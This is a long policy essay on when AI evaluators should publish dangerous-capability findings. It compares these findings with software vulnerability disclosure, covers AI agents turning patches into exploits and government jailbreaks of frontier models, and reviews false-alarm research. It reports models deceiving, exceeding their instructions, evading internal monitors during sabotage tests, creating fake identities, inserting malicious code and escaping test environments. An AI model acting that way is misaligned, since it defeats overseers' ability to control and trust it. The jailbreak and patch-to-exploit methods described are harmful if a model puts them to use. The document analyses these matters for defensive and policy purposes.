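An early leak is more dangerous now. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use, leaked before their patch was ready. Amazon said that exploit attempts reached its decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article for the investment firm a16z.

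### What AI changed in 2026

Landolt and colleagues, who modelled defender-first releases, explain that deadlines had relied on attackers not already knowing the flaw, on the vendor patching it before attackers found it independently, and on most users installing the patch before attackers could work backwards from it. AI agents make independent discovery easy, and they have made working backwards from a patch very fast.

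Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested for Epoch AI whether models could turn Firefox fixes into exploits when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Z.ai's downloadable GLM 5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has also discovered an AI framework designed for the same purpose, although the tool's existence is little evidence of how many attacks have used it.

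Real attackers have also been quick. Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign that began on 31 August against a print-management program common in schools. One operator set several hundred agents to work on two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents, running on a cheap downloadable model, built a test lab, wrote exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they took over 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

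Even a vague description of a flaw may now be enough to build an exploit. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case involving Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. After receiving a private report of a flaw, Madhavapeddy told an AI agent only to look at how the library tidies up file paths. The agent built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute, and it also found several related problems. Madhavapeddy then posted the fix in public for review. About ten minutes later, the server's logs showed probes for exactly that kind of flaw, though this may have been a coincidence because scanners try such tricks on web servers all the time.

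Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports programmer Simon Willison's comment that such speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. The speed also matters for Project Zero's early notices, which Willis said would not materially help anyone find a flaw. Those notices name only a product, whereas Madhavapeddy's agent knew which part of a small library to search. The name of a large product still leaves a lot of code to search, but agents can search more of it each year, so the notices are becoming more useful to attackers.

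Project Zero responded on 13 November with the schedule in the table above. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that assuming "zero patch-to-exploitation time" is now reasonable, though imperfect. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, keeping the details secret for another 30 days gives users a false sense of safety. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year and can no longer negotiate over each one, so it has also dropped the 14-day grace period. If Project Zero had applied a strict 90-day deadline since 2015 and vendors had not worked any faster, 298 of the 1,927 flaws (15%) would have become public without a patch, instead of 60.

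In one respect, the new rule gives vendors that patch quickly more time. If a vendor patches on day 47, the details stay private for 43 more days, compared with 30 under the old rule. A vendor that patches on day 90 gets no extra days.

Project Zero had consulted the vendors it reports to most often, who worried that an immediate cut to 30 days would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also thought it could lead vendors to fix minor flaws before serious ones, and that a vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. This is why the cut comes in stages. The invented numbers above partly support the vendors' concerns. If AI quadruples the daily loss from a secret flaw, the best deadline falls from 90 days to 45. The total loss would then be 50% higher with a 30-day deadline than with a 45-day one, because the vendor still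 wouldn't ship a patch before day 45. The 30-day deadline would help only if patching also became easier.

### Where the comparison with AI findings fails

A patch protects everyone who installs it, whoever the attacker is, but there is no patch for Heron's ability to take over a small company's network. The developer can tighten the safeguards, but there is no clear date on which the ability counts as fixed, so an evaluator can't set a deadline based on how long a fix takes. The finding that disclosure makes patches arrive nearly two and a half times as fast doesn't apply here either.

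Silvanovich says Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a single flaw was fixed, and under the new rule the answer no longer affects the disclosure date. An AI evaluator has even more reason to set a publication date that doesn't depend on whether the problem is fixed. If it promised to wait until the safeguards were adequate, it would have to agree on what "adequate" means with a company that wants to launch.

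Private notice to Heron's developer also achieves less than private notice to a software vendor. A vendor can usually repair a flaw for all its users, so telling it alone for 90 days makes sense. Heron's developer can only limit Heron, so the hospitals, water companies and small firms that might face an attack have to protect themselves, and they can't start until somebody tells them. Nearly all of their protection consists of what Arora and colleagues call workarounds, which is a reason to publish earlier. An evaluator could inform these defenders under an embargo, but there are far too many of them for it to hold, and thousands of organisations suddenly taking login pages offline would be at least as conspicuous as the changes to Linux.

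Software deadlines also have a different starting point. They run from the day of the report because the flaw is already on users' machines. An unreleased AI model is not yet in the hands of most attackers, and its developer can keep it that way by postponing the launch, which a vendor whose product is already in use can't do. Counting from the report can therefore put the deadline after the model's release. Heron's evaluator told the developer on 27 April. A 90-day deadline would fall on 26 July, 55 days after general release and six days after the weights went out. CERT/CC's 45 days would end on 11 June, also after general release. Of the deadlines in use or planned, only 30 days would have produced a public warning before general release on 1 June, and only five days before. The useful dates for an AI finding depend on the release, so a deadline copied from software could be far too long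 for one model and needlessly short for another.

Rival models resemble independent rediscovery of a software flaw, except that a vendor's patch still works when a second hacker finds the flaw, while the safeguards on Heron don't restrain an equally capable model built by another company. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for downloadable models to catch up is therefore a rough limit on how long secrecy about an ability can be useful, even if the developer handles its own model perfectly.

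An AI evaluator has an easier choice than a software researcher in one respect. Project Zero's detailed reports can help attackers. It used to argue that they made little difference because turning one into a reliable exploit took substantial skill and effort, but AI has weakened that argument. By contrast, the statement that Heron succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on a simulated network describes no flaw or method, so it doesn't help an agent find one. Even a loose description of a flaw that the model found in a real product would help. Madhavapeddy's experience is a good reason to leave out the product and the type of flaw until there is a patch, and to handle the flaw under the ordinary rules for software disclosure.

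Some rules from software disclosure can carry over to AI almost unchanged. CERT/CC publishes a vendor's statement alongside its own account even when the vendor disagrees, so the vendor can reply but cannot block publication. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and an AI evaluator that learns of real misuse has just as little reason to wait. Project Zero also publishes a list of its exceptions, which lets vendors see that its deadlines rarely move. It has made exceptions on five occasions in 12 years, covering ten entries, each listed with the number of days it took. An AI evaluator announcing its first deadline has no such record, and a developer may reasonably expect the evaluator to give way until it has published on time at least once against the developer's wishes.

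## How publication affects what developers do

Heron's evaluator published on 20 May partly to warn possible victims. It may also have hoped that the developer would strengthen the safeguards or postpone the general release, which was 12 days away. Publication could have that effect only if the developer could still make changes, cared what customers, investors or regulators thought of the finding, and would probably have done less after the private notice of 27 April alone. If the private notice would have been enough, publication could still help defenders, but it would put no useful extra pressure on the developer.

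### What developers fixed on private notice

Developers can change safeguards such as filters and account checks faster than they can change a model, because these safeguards run alongside it. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in the released product. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which planted instructions take over the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and published its account on 12 September.

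AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, AISI tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, but developing one triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

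Anthropic published a similar account on the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers found they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request. They also built a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. The testers found some weaknesses before Anthropic deployed its models and others afterwards.

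In these cases the developers acted without publicity, and publishing the details before the flaws were fixed would have helped attackers. But the companies wrote both accounts, and they have little reason to describe a report they ignored. The fixes were also a smaller burden than what Heron's evaluator might want. Repairing a filter takes some engineers' time, while postponing a launch costs the company revenue and may let a rival release first.

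### Releases that went ahead

In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final version before OpenAI released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that developers have no obligation to listen to evaluators.

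The disagreement was clearer with GPT-5.6. Four private testing organisations started work on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that before launch it dealt with everything they found. AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI tried to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI released the model anyway and disclosed AISI's expectation in the system card.

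OpenAI had a reasonable defence. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the filters' decisions in real time, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI also bans suspicious accounts. It had to judge whether those differences made the release safe enough, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

Publication is most likely to change the outcome when the developer already knows about the finding and considers the risk acceptable, as in this case. More private notice is unlikely to change its mind. If AISI had published its expectation a week before the launch, OpenAI would have had to explain its decision to customers and legislators while it could still delay. OpenAI might have gone ahead anyway, and the warning might have encouraged attackers to look for jailbreaks.

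Outsiders can't fully check a developer's decision that its safeguards are sufficient, even afterwards. OpenAI's leadership made that decision for GPT-6 Astra, drawing on an internal safeguards report. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

### Delays that began inside the company

OpenAI also delayed Astra itself because of its own test results. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and that it would expand safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI says it also held back one large training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September and listed the model's remaining weaknesses in its *Safety overview* (2026). One was that Astra could sometimes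 evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI announced its decision to slow down at the same time as it told the public that Astra might be Critical, so the announcement can't have caused the decision. But the announcement may have made the delay harder to cut short, because OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had launched the model a week later with the old safeguards.

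Later that month OpenAI shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to release it in October. The Wall Street Journal revealed on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. These problems concern the model's conduct rather than its abilities, but the case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a flagship release because of its own tests, before the public knows about them.

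Publicity may still have mattered. OpenAI had just spent two months answering questions about the Hugging Face break-in, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to act on a bad result if it expects the result to come out eventually. Expected publicity may also explain some of the fixes in 2025, much as a software vendor works faster when it knows a deadline is coming. If so, the right to publish could influence developers even when evaluators rarely use it, and private notice might work less well for evaluators that gave up the right.

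### Gemini 2.5 Pro and pressure after release

Criticism after a release has a more limited effect. On 25 March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. Google called the model experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the international commitments on testing and transparency it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google said it was honouring them.

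The first card came about two months before the model's general availability in June, so the early criticism may have sped up its publication. The critics were asking for a document and Google published one, but nothing in the dispute suggests that Google changed the model or its safeguards. The dispute also shows that a developer can answer criticism by contesting which date counts as the release.

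Like Google, OpenAI published late. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish a system card later. They also found that most companies reported tests from either before or after adding safeguards, but not both.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

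The strongest outside intervention of 2026 was a government order backed by almost no published evidence. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by switching off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone.

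Commerce has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it keeps them private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Most of what the public knew came from Anthropic, which said the concern was reported ways to jailbreak the models, and that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced AI, which explains why a jailbreak would matter but not how serious this one was.

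Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the jailbreak unlocked serious hacking ability or only a few forbidden answers. They also couldn't check Anthropic's claim that rival models had the same weakness. If Anthropic was right, the order took two models away from their users while similar ones stayed on sale. If it was wrong, Fable 5's customers had been using an unusually risky product, and security teams had no description of the threat to prepare for. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. A published test comparing several companies' models would have let people assess that suspicion.

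The reasons for ending the order were no clearer. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests, which outsiders can't test. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global (2026)).

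The order changed Anthropic's behavior. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted private requests to withdraw Fable. Bove reports that Anthropic later promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. But a legal order brought about these changes, so the case is poor evidence that publishing a finding would have had the same effect.

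Publishing would mainly have helped everyone else. The government could have stated which versions it had tested, roughly what the jailbreak made possible and whether other models failed the same test, while keeping the jailbreak itself secret. Other developers could then have checked their own safeguards, and Anthropic's customers would have had some idea of what was required for the model to return safely.

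### Refused access

A developer that dislikes an early publication can choose not to invite the evaluator back. It doesn't have to give a reason, so retaliation would be hard to prove.

One episode from 2026 suggests that developers will tolerate some embarrassment. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. By 10 August the public knew that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thanked AISI and said it looked forward to more collaboration, and AISI went on to test both Astra models. Anthropic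 withheld new models from AISI in September, but the White House's request that American agencies test first is enough to explain that. The episode was also a fairly mild test of what developers will tolerate, because AISI was reporting on events in its own test environment and OpenAI took part in the disclosure.

Some invented numbers show how much risk of losing access is worth taking. Suppose a developer properly fixes a serious problem 40% of the time if no outsider tests the model, 60% of the time after private notice and 80% of the time after publication. An evaluator expects to test six of its models. If it always stays private, it adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 fixes. If it publishes once, on the first model, and has a chance *q* of losing access to the other five, it adds

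0.4 + (1 − *q*) × 5 × 0.2 = 1.4 − *q*,

so publishing is better only if *q* is below 20%. If it publishes on every model and runs the same risk each time, it adds

0.4 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴ + *r*⁵), where *r* = 1 − *q*.

This is better than staying private as long as *q* is below about 29%. An evaluator with a standing rule can therefore accept more risk per report than one that makes a single exception. A standing rule may also provoke less retaliation, because the developer knew about the rule when it granted access.

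The result depends heavily on how much more likely a fix is after publication than after private notice alone. If publication raises the chance of a fix from 60% to only 65%, the two limits drop to 5% and about 9%. Nobody has measured the actual difference. The calculation also leaves out the value of warning defenders, which may justify publishing even when the developer ignores the finding.

### Launch dates and advertising

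A developer that knows when a critical report is due can release its model first. If Heron's developer had learned in April that the evaluator would publish on 20 May, it could have moved general release forward to 18 May, leaving two weeks less to work on the model's safeguards. Announcing the date would then have made the model more dangerous. An evaluator can reduce this incentive by reserving the right to publish as soon as the model goes on sale.

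A developer may also welcome a frightening result. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public, Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. He compared Anthropic's approach to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter (Transformer). Five months later, OpenAI introduced Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the Critical level.

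A true finding can also be good advertising. A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of how seriously it takes a finding than the tone of its announcement. OpenAI sacrificed something when it stopped some training and limited access to Astra's advanced hacking functions. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview, although scarcity may have made the model more attractive to large customers. If a company changes only its press release, the finding has put no pressure on it, and naming an outside evaluator in that release will have made the advertising more convincing.

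### What rivals learn

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned early on that a result published before deployment could alert competitors to a coming product. They might then rush out their own with less safety work. Dangerous capabilities also tend to come with general ability, so a rival could infer from a hacking score that it had fallen behind, and cut safety work to catch up.

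In the 12 days between the warning about Heron and its general release, a rival can shorten the testing of a model that is nearly ready, though it can't train a better one. If it cuts its safety tests from four weeks to one, the evaluator's report will have made the rival's model less safe while making Heron a little safer.

The events of 2026 are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic knew by then that Astra might be Critical, but it may have believed what it said about its safeguards. Showing that publication caused a race would require evidence that a company shortened its tests because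 of a rival's result, and companies rarely disclose that.

Disclosure may also push competitors towards safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported during the summer that their models had escaped test environments. A company that reads about a rival's model escaping can check its own systems before something similar happens. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers promptly tell one another about alignment problems, meaning unintended behaviour by a model, and describe only in general terms how they trained it.

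For dangerous capabilities, they suggest that developers tell one another only when a model passes certain thresholds, set high enough to hide the exact results, and wait until deployment to share more. An evaluator could follow a similar rule. Heron's evaluator could have announced in May that the model can take over a small company's network, and withheld the success rate and token budget until 1 June. Rivals would have learned less about how good Heron was, and companies preparing their defences would have lost little, since they would take much the same precautions whether the model succeeded in 4 attempts out of 10 or in 7. But outsiders, including any who wanted to use the warning to argue for a delay, would have had to take it on trust for 12 days.

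## Help to attackers, hype and false alarms

Withholding Heron's success rate until 1 June would keep it from attackers as well as rivals. How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker could do with the number. An attacker couldn't learn a method from Heron's 4 successes in 10 attempts, but would learn that the task is feasible and that Heron can do it.

### What attackers learn from a score

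| Published item | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|
| A warning that some model can take over a small network | The task is feasible |
| The model's name | Which model to jailbreak, steal or copy |
| Success rate and token budget | How reliable the attack is and roughly what it costs |
| The prompts and software tools used | Most of what is needed to repeat the test |
| Full transcripts | The working commands, the order of the steps and the dead ends to avoid |

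Learning that an attack is feasible can be enough to attract new attackers. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to attempt and earns $50,000 if it works. A criminal who thinks a model has a 10% chance of success expects to lose $5,000 and doesn't try. After reading that the model succeeds 30% of the time, the criminal expects to gain $5,000.

In hacking, a capable criminal can cheaply test how often a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so anyone with a similar model and a home-made test network could measure its success rate for a few thousand dollars. In biology, checking whether a model's instructions work takes a laboratory, materials and perhaps months. An evaluator who announces that they work could save a malicious group much of that effort, so publishing such a finding is more dangerous in biology.

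A report's technical conditions can also help attackers a little. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that each attempt on its ranges was limited to 100 million tokens and that performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker could infer that using more tokens would help. But readers need the figure to interpret the score, and the idea of giving a model more time isn't much of a secret.

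Prompts and transcripts are far more useful to an attacker. A weaker model that couldn't have planned an attack may be able to follow the transcript of one that a stronger model has already carried out.

### The H5N1 papers

Virologists argued over this kind of detail in 2011 and 2012. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that a team in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. In December, while *Science* and *Nature* were considering the two papers, a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

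The public already knew that bird flu could be made to spread between mammals. The dispute was over whether to publish the method, which scientists who monitor bird flu wanted so that they could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. One proposed compromise was to send the full papers only to people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those people or keeping the details among them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board saw revised papers in March and changed its mind in favour of publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

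The dispute delayed the papers for four to six months after the board's recommendation, and the journals then printed the methods anyway. The board had never objected to publishing the conclusions. An AI evaluator can avoid this kind of delay by putting the result and the method in separate documents and deciding who may see the method before the evaluator has a result.

### GPT-2 in 2019

A finding is hyped when people believe a model is more dangerous, or a bigger advance, than the tests support. Hype can waste defenders' money and make sceptics dismiss the next finding too.

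On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check the model without access to it. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own full-sized version, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

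When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of evidence could mean that the original warning was exaggerated, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model wasn't much use to propagandists. In February 2019, no independent evaluator had published tests of how much the full model would help someone produce propaganda, so people argued mostly from samples OpenAI had chosen.

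### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes the company's claim that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. As with GPT-2, most people had no way to check the company's claim.

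This time an outside body published test results within a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On Cooling Tower, an industrial range, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

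AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks. Nobody was defending the test ranges, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Many critics thought the announcement had exaggerated the advance. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that models had been finding software flaws for years and that the improvement was incremental. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The score rose by 16.5 percentage points and the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%, but neither figure measures how many more real companies an attacker could break into.

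AISI's results partly answer Newport, because they cover whole attacks as well as the discovery of flaws. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the other model, which looks like steady progress. It also achieved 3 complete takeovers when the other model achieved none, which looks like a new ability but is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two models were equally good and the three successes fell at random among their 20 combined attempts, all three would go to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time.

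AISI reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, which may explain why British ministers and Ofcom described the same evaluation so differently that month.

The security company AISLE supplied the critics' most widely quoted evidence. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it gave eight models the code from the FreeBSD operating system containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected it, including a small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model, which anyone can download, worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

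However, AISLE had told the models where to look. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE also described the kind of flaw and gave them some hints. In a discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter said that AISLE's models caught all 18 real flaws but also raised 12 false alarms in 18 cases without a flaw. At that rate, a program with 1,000 functions and a single flaw would produce about 667 reports, 666 of them wrong.

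AISLE responded by building a scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with equally small models and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is a much better answer to Anthropic's claim about finding flaws, but it doesn't show that the small models could write exploits or take over a network, which is what AISI tested. AISLE sells a security system and benefits commercially if buyers think the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if they think the opposite.

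Sceptical headlines could exaggerate too. The Decoder titled one article *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the article described AISI's finding that the model could take over simulated corporate networks.

In AISLE's first experiment, even small, cheap models could find a flaw when given its location and type. This is one more reason to leave those details out of a report on an unpatched flaw.

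### Whether AISI's report reduced the hype

Accusations of marketing continued after AISI's report. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos* (2026), published on 21 April, about a week after the report, describes OpenAI's chief executive accusing Anthropic of using fear to justify keeping control of AI. A test score can't establish a company's motives. David Sacks, while advising the White House on AI, had made a similar accusation over an earlier essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes Sacks as calling the company's approach "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering.

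The report also gave the announcement some official authority. Ministers cited it to British businesses on 15 April, which they could hardly have done with a company's press release. Readers may take a government test of one claim as confirmation of everything else the developer said. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks, but it did not check the claim about thousands of flaws. One more sentence listing which of Anthropic's claims AISI had tested would have made this clearer.

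On balance, the report probably reduced the hype. It gave people specific results to argue over, when previously they could only decide whether to believe Anthropic, and it stated next to the scores that the tests had no defenders. Its speed mattered, because an equally careful report in July would have arrived long after boards had set their budgets and columnists had made up their minds. But nobody seems to have measured whether it changed readers' opinions, so this conclusion rests on what the report contained.

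### Do false alarms stop people listening?

Even an accurate finding can look like a false alarm if no attack follows. Attackers may not have used the capability, or the defences may have worked, and the public usually can't tell which. Sabin (2026) worries in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that people will ignore the next serious warning. One example is the October 2026 panic over the PHP flaws, which turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. But Sabin doesn't show that anyone has stopped responding to warnings. The best evidence on that comes from weather forecasting, where people receive many warnings and researchers can track what happens after each one.

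Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The benefit of longer lead times was about the same size. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

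Later surveys make the explanation less certain. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the warnings were more accurate. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter, but people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to do so.

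One study relied on a survey, in which people may say they took shelter when they didn't, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are hard to misreport. But the areas with many false alarms may also have had weaker houses or other disadvantages that Simmons and Sutter's statistics didn't fully account for. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can lead to deaths but don't always do so.

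*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that varied the false-alarm rate. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

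In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings from real computer use. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a website's encryption certificate, which often appear because the site's owner made a harmless mistake. They clicked through only 23.2% of the warnings about malicious software, which are rarely false. This fits the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, but it doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of warning also looked different. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings, so a warning's design clearly matters.

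Some of this applies to AI findings, with large differences. A company might receive only a handful of serious AI warnings a year, so its staff have less chance to get used to them than web users have with browser warnings. An AI warning may never be proved right or wrong, whereas a tornado warning is settled within an hour. Acting on the warning can also take more than the few minutes lost sheltering from a tornado. A security manager who persuades the board to replace an old system has spent money and put their credibility at risk. A single apparent false alarm might therefore harm that manager more than dozens of false tornado warnings harm a household.

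In the earlier model of exposed organisations, 30 days of lead time reduced average exposure from 76 days to 60, with 30% of organisations ignoring the warning. If past false alarms raised that share to 39%, average exposure would return to 76 days, cancelling the benefit of the lead time. The loss of trust would also affect later warnings, while the 30 days help only once. No study has measured how much one false alarm about AI changes the share of organisations that ignore warnings.

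LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that an evaluator should state how confident it is and the conditions under which the warning holds, rather than wait for certainty. Heron's evaluator did this by giving a range for the success rate and saying that nobody had defended the network. The finding will still be correct even if no small company suffers an attack that summer.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

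In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an unreleased AI model had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking and commerce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that the rumour reached local television news and that people online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic said nothing until the evening of Monday 30 November, when it published a paper about a theoretical quantum attack on newer encryption standards. Parekh also cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument in the New York Times that AI companies profit from such panics. Earlier that Monday, Anthropic's chief executive had called for more regulation of frontier AI, and the company's shares had jumped.

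A real warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use. It told the operators of America's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA didn't name the companies or the weakened algorithms.

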